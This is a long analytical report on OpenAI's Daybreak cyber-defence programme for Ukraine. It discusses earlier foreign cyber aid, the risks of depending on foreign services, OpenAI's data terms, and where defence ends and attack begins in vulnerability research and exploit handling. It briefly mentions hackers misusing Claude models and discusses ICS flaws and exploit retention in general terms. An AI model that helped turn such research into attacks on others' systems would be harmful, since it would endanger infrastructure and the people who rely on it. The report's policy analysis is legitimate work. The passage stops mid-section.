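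Anthropic has reported that hackers linked to Russia used its Claude models against Ukrainian organisations. The hackers copied the contents of mailboxes at two or more makers of drone components and stole the development kit for a military drone manufacturer's computer vision system. Ukrainian defenders can learn what to look for from such disclosures, which are most useful if they arrive while the intruders are still at work.

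Microsoft supports training through the CDTO Campus programme, in which more than 130 public sector leaders have learned to use cloud and AI tools.

AI may have contributed less to Ukraine's war effort than these agreements suggest. In *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare*, Noah Sylvia of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research institute, argues that connecting systems and data under strong authority has mattered more on the battlefield than AI and automation. The same may be true of cyber defence, because an AI model can't do much to protect a ministry's servers if nobody knows which ones it owns.

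### The partnerships side by side

| Partner | What it supplied | Main Ukrainian users | Who paid | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Donated cloud services; shared warnings of attacks | Government, schools, regional authorities | Microsoft | Mostly civilian |
| Amazon | Donated transfer and storage of data | Ministries, universities, companies | Amazon, at least at first | Mostly civilian |
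| Google and Mandiant | Donated flood protection, office software and responders | Government, embassies, infrastructure operators | Google | Mostly civilian |
| Cloudflare | Donated flood protection | Government agencies, companies, charities | Cloudflare | Mostly civilian |
| Tallinn Mechanism | Purchased equipment and services; training | State bodies, energy and municipal companies | Donor governments | Civilian |
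| Google | Models for jointly developed AI services | The ministry, Kyivstar | Unclear | Civilian |
| Palantir | Data analysis software; joint work on battlefield data | Armed forces, Brave1 | Unclear | Largely military |
| Clearview AI | Donated face recognition | Defence ministry and other agencies | Clearview AI | Military and police |
| OpenAI | Donated access to Daybreak | Unnamed "Ukrainian teams" | OpenAI | Civilian, as announced |

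"Mostly civilian" is a judgement about the named users. A cloud service that holds tax records can also hold a defence agency's files, and outsiders can't see how much capacity each takes up.

### Did the early cyber aid work?

Russian hackers did not paralyse Ukraine in the first days of the invasion, though many analysts had expected them to, and researchers have been arguing about the reason since 2022. For *Private-public initiatives for cybersecurity* (2025), Axon, Saunders and colleagues interviewed people from companies, governments and research institutes about the foreign help Ukraine received. They consider it reasonable to conclude that Ukraine's cyber defences were effective, but say the reasons for the limited damage are unclear.

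According to figures from the head of the State Service, Ukraine recorded 2,194 incidents in 2022, of which 1,048 were "major or critical", and 2,554 in 2023, of which 367 were serious. The serious share fell from 48% to 14%. Foreign help could explain part of that fall, but, as with the drop in serious incidents in 2025, it is unclear from the counts whether defence improved or Russia turned to spying. The service may also have changed how it graded incidents.

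Axon and colleagues set out other researchers' explanations for why Russia's cyberattacks had so little strategic effect. Some credit Ukraine's defence. Others think Russia held back its best cyber weapons at the start, preferred covert work and propaganda to disruption, or was unprepared. Bateman (2022) looked at the same question in *Russia’s Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*.

Google's evidence fits both strong defence and poor Russian planning. Mandiant saw more destructive attacks in the first four months of 2022 than in the previous eight years, but after that the pace slowed and the attacks seemed less coordinated. Defenders may have been blocking more of them, or Russian groups may equally have used up access they had spent months preparing, which would have forced them to improvise.

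Early assessments also became outdated. In August 2023, Ukrainian sources said no major system had gone down since the invasion began, but four months later attackers brought down Kyivstar's network.

The aid is also hard to separate from Ukraine's own preparation, because each depended on the other. Amazon could take the state's registers abroad so quickly only because parliament had just changed the law. Years of Russian attacks had also created a community of Ukrainian specialists who knew and trusted one another. The NATO centre's survey of 39 people at 21 organisations found that personal contacts often worked better than official channels in a crisis, and that people coordinated largely through Signal and WhatsApp. Without such contacts, foreign companies might have struggled to find the right engineer on the first night, and another country would probably have got less out of the same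 donations.

Several other assessments are cautious. Beecroft (2022), in *Evaluating the International Support to Ukrainian Cyber Defense*, found that the help had increased Ukraine's capabilities but that those involved were not declaring victory. Another paper from the Carnegie Endowment, the American research institute that published both Beecroft and Bateman, warned that its conclusions rested on "highly imperfect" knowledge of a single, ongoing war. CDAC (2024) concluded from its meetings with companies and officials that, after two years of aid, no organisation or government had a deep understanding of how to assess that aid. This admission carries some weight because CDAC had reason to report success.

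The evidence is strongest for moving data abroad, because it doesn't depend on guessing what Russian hackers might have done. Russian forces seized data centres in Kherson and fired missiles at the government's own data centres, and the copies elsewhere survived. Protection against denial-of-service attacks can be measured by the traffic it blocks, though most of these attacks would have taken websites offline for hours rather than destroyed anything. Threat warnings are harder to judge. Microsoft can show that it detected FoxBlade and wrote signatures within three hours, but not how many machines FoxBlade would otherwise have wiped.

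Researchers agree more readily that the effort has been slowing. Aspen Digital's *Cyber Defense Assistance and Ukraine* (2025) attributed the slowdown to a lack of resources and growing fatigue. According to The Record's *Western cyber aid to Ukraine faces strain as Russia's war drags on*, the same study credited the aid with helping Ukraine withstand floods of traffic, secure its cloud systems and remove Russian intruders. The US government had delivered more than $82 million over two years. OpenAI's offer runs against the slowdown. Microsoft's extension to 2027 does so only in part, since its help seems to be worth less per year than at the start.

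### What is new about Daybreak

The basic arrangement follows a familiar pattern in which an American company offers its product free, says it will protect civilians, and announces the offer beside a Ukrainian official at an international event. Microsoft did much the same in Lisbon in 2022 and in Gdańsk in 2026. Foreign companies have also held sensitive Ukrainian data before.

InternetUA reported that Jamie MacColl, a senior research fellow at RUSI, told the BBC that before Daybreak, Ukraine already had AI tools from OpenAI's competitors, including Google. InternetUA did not say which tools he meant, so they may have been general assistants rather than security tools. It added that having several competing systems gives Ukrainian teams more choice, but that the teams need to coordinate so the systems don't duplicate work during an incident.

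Daybreak is a newer type of help, meant to let Ukrainian teams find and repair flaws in their own software before anyone attacks. Most of the early aid either kept a service running during an attack or moved data out of danger, while Mandiant's responders looked for intruders who had already got in. Ukraine could already pay specialists to look for flaws, through a penetration test for example, but a model can examine far more code than the specialists Ukraine can afford. OpenAI also offers approved defenders a model that refuses fewer requests, whereas ministries did not need special permission to ask Cloudflare about sensitive security topics.

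The new help also requires more work from its users. A ministry can benefit from protection against traffic floods without hiring anyone, but its engineers have to fix the flaws that Daybreak lists. The early partnerships that relied on local staff, such as the Amazon transfer, succeeded partly because those staff set aside their other work for a few weeks, which they cannot do for years of routine patching.

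OpenAI's terms are vaguer than Microsoft's. Microsoft has named the types of institution that get its free services and given an end date 18 months ahead. OpenAI has published neither detail for Ukraine.

Daybreak and the Tallinn Mechanism could complement each other, because donor money can buy replacement equipment and test copies of important systems, which OpenAI's credits cannot. If Daybreak found a serious flaw in a regional water company's controllers, the Tallinn partners could fund new controllers. At the 2026 pace, though, the request would join dozens of others awaiting approval while the flaw remained unfixed. Prokopenko's proposed fund would be more useful if it covered urgent repairs before an attack as well as after one.

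## What each side gains, and what Ukraine risks by relying on a company

Ukraine reportedly pays nothing for Daybreak. It could be a gift, a trial that OpenAI hopes will lead to a sale, or an exchange for something other than money. The ministry needs to know which, because it should budget for the end of a trial and should know what it is handing over in an exchange.

### Gift, trial or exchange

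Kushneruk described the cooperation as two-way. OpenAI would supply advanced models and training, while Ukrainian teams would contribute experience of responding to attacks in conditions that are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Only Antipov reports this, and he paraphrases it in Russian, so Kushneruk's exact words are uncertain. Antipov adds that OpenAI sees Ukraine partly as a place to test defensive AI under constant pressure, but he doesn't attribute that view to anyone at the company.

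According to UNITED24 Media's *OpenAI Gives Ukraine Daybreak Cyber Tool to Defend Critical Infrastructure From Cyberattacks*, RUSI researcher Jamie MacColl told the BBC that the motives of Western technology companies in general are partly altruistic and partly practical, since companies can gain valuable data and intelligence from an active war.

Suppose a model labels an unusual sign-in as harmless, and a Ukrainian analyst later finds that Russian hackers had taken over a contractor's account. If the analyst reports the mistake, OpenAI can turn it into a test for its next model. OpenAI's own staff would struggle to invent tests as realistic, because they don't have a hostile state working against them every day. If the next model detects this kind of attack, both Ukraine and OpenAI's paying customers benefit.

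OpenAI also gets an example to show other buyers. *OpenAI, Ukraine partner on 'Daybreak' program to protect power grids* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Baker felt "urgency" to reach similar agreements with other governments and industries, and that Altman had met American power companies in July to discuss protecting the grid with AI. At the announcement, Naz Durakoğlu, a senior Senate aide, called Ukraine's experience a "huge wake-up call" for members of both parties. American utilities would probably be more interested in a tool that had worked in Ukraine than in one that had only done well in OpenAI's tests.

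Free wartime services have turned into paid ones before. Sampson writes in *The Algorithmic Bargain*, a critical commentary, that Palantir at first charged Ukraine nothing and has since become "structurally embedded" in the country's military AI. SpaceX donated some of Ukraine's early Starlink terminals and service, then asked the Pentagon in September 2022 to take over the funding. CNN put the cost at nearly $400 million for the next 12 months. Musk publicly withdrew the request that October, but by June 2023 the Pentagon had a contract to buy Starlink service for Ukraine.

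OpenAI may still be acting out of generosity, since Ukraine is not a rich customer and helping it makes OpenAI a more attractive target for Russian hackers and pranksters. But the arrangement is more an exchange than a gift, because both sides expect something useful from it. The problem is that Ukraine's side of the exchange has no published limits.

OpenAI's contribution to Ukraine is also easy to overstate, because its $1 billion pledge was for defenders worldwide and nobody has published Ukraine's share. Johnson's article links the pledge directly to the Ukrainian initiative, but OpenAI had made it three weeks earlier.

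### What OpenAI may do with Ukrainian data

Under OpenAI's standard business terms, customers own what they send and what the models return. OpenAI does not train its models on this material unless the customer agrees, but it may process the material to provide the service, enforce its rules and comply with the law. When a customer's own software uses a model through OpenAI's API, OpenAI normally keeps records of the requests for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and authorised staff may read them.

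Personal accounts have looser terms, which let OpenAI train on a user's conversations unless the user switches this off. An engineer who joined Daybreak as an individual should check that setting before uploading a hospital's code.

A court can also override a deletion period. In May 2025 a US judge in the New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT and API outputs that it would otherwise have deleted, and OpenAI had to keep new ones until late September. The order exempted ChatGPT Enterprise and customers with zero data retention, which Daybreak approval does not include. If Ukrainian requests fell under a similar order, descriptions of unrepaired flaws could stay on OpenAI's servers for months longer than the ministry expected.

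The ban on training protects Ukrainian files, but OpenAI can still learn in other ways. If an analyst explains in a meeting how a Russian group disguised its commands, the company can use that knowledge without keeping any Ukrainian logs. It can also see which tasks Ukrainians use the models for most and where the models fail. These insights may be the more valuable return for OpenAI. Ukraine might be glad to provide them, but the ministry could reasonably ask for something specific in exchange, such as early access to improvements that came from Ukrainian reports.

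Ukraine already bargains with its battlefield data. In January 2026 Fedorov, the newly appointed defence minister, called the country's store of war data one of its "cards" in negotiations, according to OODA Loop's *Ukraine to share wartime combat data with allies to help train AI*. An article in Lawfare explains that the data is valuable because developers of military AI need real combat data, which artificial data cannot reliably replace. It also warns that having valuable data does not guarantee leverage, because much depends on the structure of the deal.

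Ukraine decides who enters the Dataroom and what drone footage they may use, but cyber data could reach OpenAI through analysts' routine work, without anyone in Kyiv deciding to trade it.

### When help becomes dependence

A country depends on a service if losing it would do serious harm, replacing it would take a long time, and someone else can cut it off. Ukraine would not depend on a tool it could replace in an afternoon, however useful, or on a program that nobody outside the country could switch off.

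Daybreak is probably not that important to Ukraine yet, since neither OpenAI nor the ministry has named a Ukrainian organisation that relies on it. But it could soon become important. Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos told the BBC that help for Ukraine's capable but heavily burdened defenders could be "a valuable force multiplier", and Kushneruk said the main benefit in nearly every task would be speed.

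The harm from suddenly losing access would depend on the task. A team that uses Daybreak to look for flaws in old software would find fewer new ones, but it would keep its list of known flaws and the patches it has installed. Relying on a model to sort alerts is riskier. For example, nine analysts could just about check 400 alerts a day at ten minutes each. If a model set aside all but 60, two analysts could check those, and their manager could move the other seven to patching. If access then ended at the start of a working day, the two analysts could check only 96 of that day's 400 alerts in their eight-hour shifts. The manager could call the other seven back, unless they had left or joined the army.

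The tool is the same in both cases. The team with the alerts became dependent because it gave away its spare capacity, which it could have avoided.

Replacing OpenAI's model would probably take weeks. Ukraine already has AI tools from OpenAI's competitors, and a team can switch its software to another general model within days. Switching to a restricted security model takes longer because the new supplier has to vet the team first. Staff would also have to connect the new model to their logs, repeat their accuracy tests and get approval from whoever is responsible for the network's security. A team that had done all this in advance might switch overnight.

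OpenAI can end the service, and in practice the US government can too. When OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 in June 2026, the White House asked it to begin with selected partners and approved each customer individually, according to NV's *OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 access amid White House concerns*, which cites TechCrunch. Ukraine is due to receive a model from the same family. The US government has also used export controls to suspend two of Anthropic's models, so neither company can guarantee access on its own.

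The service could also end for lack of money. The subsidy may run out around March 2027, or earlier or later depending on how quickly it is used, and OpenAI may have funded Ukraine's access separately. Once the money runs out, OpenAI could extend the free access, offer a discount or charge its normal price.

At a hypothetical average price of $5 per million tokens, a team that used a billion tokens a month would pay $60,000 a year, which a ministry or a donor could afford. If Ukraine used 300 billion tokens a month, as NATO did at its peak, it would pay $18 million a year, about half of what the Tallinn Mechanism's partners had allocated in 2026 by their Rome meeting. Most Ukrainian teams would need far less, but a team that applied to the donors only in March might wait months for an answer.

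### Services that other people switched off

Ukraine has already lost foreign services at bad moments. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk ordered SpaceX staff to cut Starlink coverage in late September 2022, as Ukrainian troops advanced in the south. The affected areas included part of the Kherson region. At least a hundred terminals lost service. Soldiers lost contact with one another, and drones and artillery units lost the connections they used to find targets. Reuters' sources said Musk feared that a Ukrainian advance could provoke a Russian nuclear response. SpaceX called the report inaccurate and said it was fully committed to serving Ukraine.

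Musk has confirmed a different refusal from the same month. Ukraine asked SpaceX to turn on coverage as far as Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, so that sea drones could attack the Russian fleet. He said that agreeing would have made the company complicit in "a major act of war". Starlink already had no coverage there, so SpaceX did not switch anything off, but the Ukrainians planning the operation could not overrule him.

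In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink if Ukraine did not accept a deal on its minerals. Musk called the report false. On 9 March he wrote that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse" if he turned the system off, and added later that day that he would never do so. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, said that Poland was paying about $50 million a year for the service and might have to look for another supplier. Poland had the same worry about losing the service as a country receiving it for free, although it could threaten to spend its money elsewhere.

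Ukraine lost access to some American satellite imagery in March 2025. The United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine around 5 March, while pressing Zelenskyy to negotiate with Russia. Two days later the satellite company Maxar confirmed that the US government had temporarily suspended Ukrainian accounts in a federal programme that distributes commercial imagery. Maxar said its customers decide how to share the data they buy, and the American agency in charge said it was following the administration's directive on support to Ukraine. The suspension resulted from a policy change by the government that paid for the images, not from a loss of confidence by Maxar or rule-breaking by Ukrainian users. Access returned after American and Ukrainian officials met in Jeddah on 11 March.

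Microsoft, by contrast, withdrew services from an Israeli military unit after press reports about how the unit used them. In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review and found evidence that supported parts of the report. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the defence ministry, because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data elsewhere in the days after the first article.

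Smith also said the decision did not affect Microsoft's work to protect Israel's cybersecurity. This is mildly encouraging for Ukraine, since it suggests a company may keep supplying a defensive service after withdrawing others from the same government. A Ukrainian team that used Daybreak to attack a Russian network would lose the advantage of being a defensive user, and might cause other Ukrainian teams to lose access as well.

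The US military now fears the same kind of control. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld, by two votes to one, the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

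The ruling grew out of a political quarrel, not a technical finding that Anthropic would sabotage anything. In August a California court had found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear its case. But the worry applies to any model that runs on its developer's computers. OpenAI could keep a Ukrainian account open but make it less useful, for example by replacing the model with one that refused to write exploits. An analyst might notice only when a test that had worked for weeks failed.

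These cases were exceptions among the services Ukraine uses. Microsoft's free cloud services continued through the tension of spring 2025, and the company has since extended them. The exceptions show that Ukraine can lose a service for reasons unrelated to its users' behaviour and may get little warning, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how likely OpenAI is to withdraw.

### Who chooses which governments get help

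OpenAI chooses its government partners by its own criteria, within the limits Washington sets. The known recipients of its cyber tools, such as NATO, ENISA and defenders in France, Germany and Poland, are mostly American allies. According to UNN's *OpenAI presented a new AI-based cyber tool to the US government*, when OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber it gave closed briefings to US federal agencies, state governments and members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand).

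OpenAI's reasons are partly political. In May 2025 it launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme that helps governments build data centres and adopt its products. In the launch text, which Belshaw quotes in *Authoritarian versions of AI used to consolidate power*, OpenAI promised to support countries that wanted "democratic AI" and called close partnership with the US government the best way to advance it. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now heads the programme, contributed a statement to the Ukrainian announcement, though OpenAI did not say that Ukraine's Daybreak access was formally part of the programme.

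OpenAI has not applied the democratic principle strictly. The first partner under OpenAI for Countries was the United Arab Emirates, whose hereditary rulers do not face competitive national elections. The Emirates could offer money, energy and land for a very large data centre. That doesn't prove that money decides who gets cyber tools, which are a different product, but it makes "democratic AI" a poor guide to which countries OpenAI will help next.

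OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Ukraine until February 2023, when Fedorov announced that the ministry had secured access after official letters, calls and meetings with the company's leaders (ForkLog's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT goes live in Ukraine*). The block remained in the occupied territories. The ministry's good contacts and famous cause put it in a position to get the decision changed. Moldova, which also faces Russian hackers but has a much smaller market and fewer people in San Francisco, might have found that harder.

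Letting a company decide whom to help has advantages. OpenAI announced help for Ukraine within three weeks of promising to support partner countries, while dozens of Tallinn projects were waiting for donors. Its engineers know better than most officials what a new model can do and how people might misuse it. A company can also refuse a government that spies on its own citizens, even if that government is friendly with Washington. In a cybersecurity action plan introduced by Baker, OpenAI says it wants to give trusted actors across society access to defensive tools and to work through democratic institutions.

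Public rules would let a government know in advance how to qualify for access, and give it a way to appeal. They would also make it harder for a company to favour countries where it hoped to sell data centres. The law already regulates who may receive weapons and sensitive technology, and arguably it should treat a model that can break into well-defended systems the same way.

However, rules made in Washington would not necessarily protect Ukraine. The US government suspended Ukraine's access to satellite imagery in March 2025 and approved the first users of GPT-5.6 one by one. An agreement among several allied states would be steadier, because no state could change it alone, but negotiating it would take much longer than OpenAI expects attackers to need to catch up.

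A reasonable compromise would let companies start helping a government quickly but use public rules to limit how they could stop. A supplier of security tools to hospitals and power companies might have to give reasons and reasonable notice before withdrawing them, except in an emergency. These duties could make companies more reluctant to start helping, so the notice period for free services would need to be short.

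### What Ukraine can do about it

Having several suppliers protects against the failure of any one of them. Besides vetting, this mostly takes staff time, since analysts have to learn each system and check that it works. If the suppliers are OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, a single American export order could stop all three. A European supplier such as Mistral would spread that risk better, though its models might be weaker at security work.

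An open-weight model running in Ukraine would be the strongest protection against withdrawal, since its developer could not switch it off. Defenders may not need a frontier model for much of their work. Ilves and Rogers report in *Ukraine Combats AI Cyberattacks* (2026) that Ukraine's defenders rely on small, specialised models, which let small teams of engineers protect large military units. Danylo Tsvok, chief AI officer at the Ministry of Digital Transformation, also argues in the ministry's *Artificial Intelligence in courts and Diia* that small models use resources more efficiently. The ministry is working with the data centre company Beyond.pl on an "AI Factory", a state computing system for AI, and its AI centre is to get access to Nvidia's DGX B200 machines.

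One of those machines has eight AI chips and costs roughly half a million dollars. It can draw about 14 kilowatts, or around 125 megawatt-hours over a year at full power, in a country whose power stations are under attack. Ukraine would also need engineers to maintain the machine and a backup in case a missile hit the building. It could keep the backup in Poland, but would then be relying on another country again. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and some Ukrainian agencies may not want to trust those models with security work, even on their own machines.

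The ministry says its national language model is two and a half to three times cheaper than foreign ones, according to The Public's *Ukraine is creating its own AI*. That is encouraging for public services, but price is a poor guide to a model's value in cyber defence, where missing a serious flaw can be very expensive.

At almost no cost, OpenAI could promise in writing to give, for example, 90 days' warning before ending free access or replacing a model that a Ukrainian team relied on. It would still need the right to close a stolen or misused account at once, but the contract should specify that one such account does not justify cutting off every team. Ukraine would have to give something in return, perhaps regular reports on what worked, which it may already be providing. A contract cannot bind the US government, so the notice period would help most if OpenAI changed its service for commercial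 reasons or the subsidy ended.

Every other fallback depends on trained local staff. A team could work without Daybreak one day a month, checking alerts by hand or with a local model. This would take about 5% of its working time and quickly show which skills it was losing. Training also adds salary costs, and private companies and the army want the same people. Ilves and Rogers report that thousands of IT specialists volunteered through informal networks in 2022, but warn that volunteers tire and move on. Ukraine can't count on them to return whenever a foreign service stops.

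The ministry doesn't need to do all of this at once. It could start with a notice period and monthly practice days, which are cheap, and sort alerts with a model that Ukraine controls wherever one is accurate enough. It would then use Daybreak mainly to find and check flaws, where OpenAI's models have the clearest advantage and suddenly losing access would do the least immediate harm.

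## Where defence ends and attack begins

Looking for flaws is probably the best use Ukrainian teams can make of Daybreak, but many attacks also begin that way. Such a tool is called dual use because it can serve both protective and harmful purposes, or both civilian and military ones. In September OpenAI offered Ukraine help with cyber defence only, so whether a team stays within the offer depends on what counts as defence.

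### Capability, target and aim

There are three main ways to decide:

- By capability: a tool is defensive if it can protect a system but can't help anyone attack one.
- By target: work is defensive if the user owns the system or has permission to test it.
- By aim: work is defensive if the user is trying to protect something.

Capability is the easiest to check, because an engineer can examine a tool without knowing who uses it. Cloudflare's protection against traffic floods passes this test, since nobody can use it to break into a Russian ministry's network. But the test would rule out most of what penetration testers use. Cobalt Strike, a commercial program that imitates an attacker, has long been used both by companies to test their defences and by criminals with stolen copies. An AI model that finds software flaws would also fail.

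There are usually records of ownership and permission, so an outsider can often check the target as well. The aim is much harder to check. An analyst who asks an AI model how to break into a particular Russian router may be planning an attack, or may want to know how Russian hackers would get into the same type of router in Kharkiv.

Daybreak's rules rely mainly on target and aim, requiring permission and forbidding malicious intent. When OpenAI expanded trusted access in April 2026, Axios described the change as a shift from restricting what models can do to checking who uses them. Capability still matters, because Blue users get no specialised cyber model.

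OpenAI has also changed how it describes the riskier work. Earlier in November, its help page listed "authorized offensive testing" among Daybreak's uses. By 30 November, OpenAI had replaced that phrase with "authorized security assessments", though the rule about permission was the same. The older phrase was more direct, since penetration testers do attack the system.

An AI model's capabilities don't determine whether its use is defence or attack. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models* reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber found two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites, and that an attacker could have combined them. Google later fixed one of them. Until a fix arrived, the same analysis would have been just as useful to someone trying to break into Chrome users' computers.

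### Five cases

The table applies the three definitions to five kinds of work that a Ukrainian team might want to do. The last column refers to Daybreak's general rules because Ukraine's terms are not public.

| Case | Could the work help an attacker? | Whose system is it? | Aim | Under Daybreak's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning a hospital's own code | Yes, if other hospitals run the same code | The hospital's | Protection | Allowed |
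| Penetration test of a Ukrainian power company | Yes | The company's, with its permission | Protection | Allowed, usually with Red |
| Studying a flaw in industrial equipment that Russia also uses | Yes | A Ukrainian owner's in the test, a Russian owner's in an attack | Depends on what the team does next | Study allowed, attack banned |
| Disabling a server from which an attack is running | Yes | Somebody else's | Protection | Banned without the owner's permission |
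| Securing a military command system | Yes | The armed forces' | Protection of a system used for fighting | Possible with OpenAI's approval |

Every case fails the capability test, even the hospital's, so a ministry that applied the test strictly would have to stop using AI tools to find flaws.

The hospital meets the criteria for target and aim if it owns the code or the maker allows the scan. The power company meets them too, but its permission has limits. If the tester gets into the company's control room and finds a working connection to the national grid operator, following it would show how far a Russian intruder could get. But the grid operator has not agreed to the test, so the tester has to stop and ask. If the power company hires an outside firm, that firm may be an OpenAI partner with its own access to the model. A press release carried by Pipeline lists the safeguards for such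 work, which can include a defined scope, logging and human oversight. The partner keeps control of the model and does not hand it to the power company.

Disabling an attacking server can serve a defensive aim even though the target is someone else's machine. If a rented server in the Netherlands were flooding a Ukrainian emergency call centre with traffic, disabling it would protect people, but the server would belong to a Dutch hosting company and might also run an innocent customer's website. Daybreak's rules forbid the team to break into the server. The team can block the traffic, and it can ask the hosting company or the Dutch police to shut the server down, which may take hours.

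This case also exposes a gap in OpenAI's abuse policy, which requires "proper authorization" but doesn't specify who can give it. A Ukrainian commander could argue that an order under Ukrainian law is enough. The more natural reading is that the system's owner must agree, especially since the help page refers to permission to "test or analyze" a system, and disabling a server is neither. OpenAI could remove the doubt by stating that the owner must agree.

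Securing a military command system such as Delta would meet the criteria of target and aim as easily as securing the hospital, because the team would be patching its own side's software to keep Russian hackers out. But Delta helps Ukrainian troops find and strike targets, so this defensive work would still be military. OpenAI counts defence organisations among Daybreak's users, but its offer to Ukraine covers civilian infrastructure, so it would not extend to Delta.

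### A flaw that Russia shares

The remaining case is the hardest. Suppose a Ukrainian electricity company opens and closes its circuit breakers with a small computer called an industrial controller, and Russian power companies bought the same model before the war. The Ukrainian company owns its controller, so its engineers are allowed to examine it with Daybreak. They find that anyone who can reach the controller over the network can send it commands without a password, and they write a short exploit to prove it.

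So far the work is plainly defensive. The engineers then have a choice:

- They can tell the maker, which will probably issue a patch. Russian owners may install it as well.
- They can protect Ukrainian controllers quietly, for example by filtering the commands, and tell nobody outside the country.
- They can give the exploit to military intelligence for use against Russian power stations.

The quiet option protects Ukraine and leaves Russia exposed, but it also leaves Polish and Moldovan companies exposed if they use the same controller. The filter protects only the Ukrainian sites whose engineers know they need it, so officials would have to tell hundreds of engineers about the flaw, any of whom might reveal it.

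Both sides in this war have attacked industrial equipment. In January 2024, hackers used malware called FrostyGoop against heating controllers in Lviv, and more than 600 apartment buildings lost heat in freezing weather. That April, a pro-Ukrainian group called Blackjack said it had disabled a network of sensors that monitored Moscow's underground infrastructure. The security company Claroty studied Blackjack's malware and concluded that it had probably damaged the devices connecting the sensors rather than the sensors themselves.

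OpenAI's rules ban the attack on a Russian power station, but its records might show nothing wrong. They would contain a Ukrainian company's test of its own controller, followed perhaps by a request for a filter. An officer could later copy the exploit onto another computer and use it without an AI model, so OpenAI would not see the attack.

Keeping the flaw is also risky, because somebody else may find it. Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a secret stock of flaws in a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris used different data in *Taking Stock* (2017) and put the rate at 15–20%. If an agency keeps ten flaws, each with the same independent chance of discovery, the chance that outsiders find at least one within a year is about 44% at the 5.7% rate and about 80% at the 15% rate. Both estimates predate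 capable AI models. Russian hackers can now use a model to search the same controller for flaws, so today's rates are probably higher.

Software flaws that governments keep secret can also leak. The US National Security Agency (NSA) kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years and built an exploit for it called EternalBlue. It warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen its tools, and Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017. The thieves published the exploit in April. In June, Russian military hackers used it in NotPetya, malware that spread through Ukrainian accounting software and wiped computers in many countries, with Ukraine among the worst hit.

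Disclosure would not help Russia as quickly as it might seem. Russian operators probably face the same delays in patching industrial equipment as Ukrainian ones, and many Western makers stopped serving Russian customers after the invasion. The Ukrainian government could also warn Ukrainian companies before the maker publishes anything. CERT Polska faced a similar choice when it used OpenAI's models to find flaws in MikroTik routers, which Russians also use. It reported the flaws to the maker.

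Disclosing a flaw in a controller that runs Ukraine's own grid therefore seems the better choice in most cases. The case for disclosure could be weaker if hardly anyone in Ukraine or allied countries used the equipment, but a team looking for flaws in its own systems would rarely come across it.

### How governments decide what to keep

Several governments admit that they keep some security flaws secret and have published their procedures for deciding which. The United States released the current version of its Vulnerabilities Equities Process in November 2017. An agency that learns of a new, unpublished flaw reports it to a secretariat at the NSA, which tells the other agencies involved. They have five working days to say whether the flaw matters to them. Their experts then discuss it, and a board with members from security and civilian departments decides whether to keep it secret.

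The board considers how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how valuable the flaw would be for intelligence or military operations. If the board votes to disclose, the government tries to tell the maker within seven working days. If the board votes to keep the flaw secret, it reviews the decision every year. But agreements with foreign partners or private companies can exclude a flaw from the process. The government reported disclosing 39 flaws in the 2023 budget year and did not say how many it had kept secret.

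Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, published a similar process in 2018. Its starting position is that disclosure is in the national interest, so people who want to keep a flaw secret have to justify doing so. Experts discuss each flaw first, and senior officials settle the difficult cases. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre, GCHQ's defensive arm, has a leading role.

Ukraine does not appear to have published anything comparable. Its rules instead deal with how to let outsiders look for flaws without treating them as criminals. In March 2022 parliament changed the criminal code so that searching for vulnerabilities is not illegal interference if it follows an official procedure. The government approved that procedure in May 2023, and system owners can use it to invite researchers to test their systems on stated terms. Neither rule covers what a state agency should do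 with a flaw in a controller that Russia also uses.

OpenAI's help page permits "controlled vulnerability research" but does not require users to report a flaw in someone else's product to the maker. The ministry could require this of every team that gets Daybreak through it, with a deadline of perhaps 30 days and written reasons for any delay. Ukraine would give up some flaws it could have used as weapons, but OpenAI and the equipment makers would have much more reason to trust the ministry's teams.

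### A government with motive and staff

The best reason to doubt that Daybreak will stay defensive is that Ukraine wants to attack Russian networks and has people who know how. Russia has bombed Ukrainian power stations for years, so an official who held a working exploit for the Russian grid would come under pressure to hand it over, and might think it wrong to refuse.

Some of the same institutions both defend networks and attack them. The SBU investigates attacks on Ukrainian networks, and in January 2024 Reuters reported, citing a source, that hackers linked to the agency had broken into a Moscow internet provider in revenge for the attack on Kyivstar. A month earlier, Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, the HUR, had announced that it had attacked Russia's tax service. An analyst who uses Daybreak to study an intrusion might work in the same agency as people who plan intrusions.

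On 26 February 2022, two days after the full-scale invasion began, Fedorov, who headed the ministry, announced the "IT Army" and sent volunteers to a Telegram channel for tasks. The channel listed Russian targets, including banks, energy companies and government websites. At its peak it had about 300,000 subscribers, though many probably only watched. Most attacks flooded the targets with traffic, and volunteers could join in by installing a program and leaving it running.

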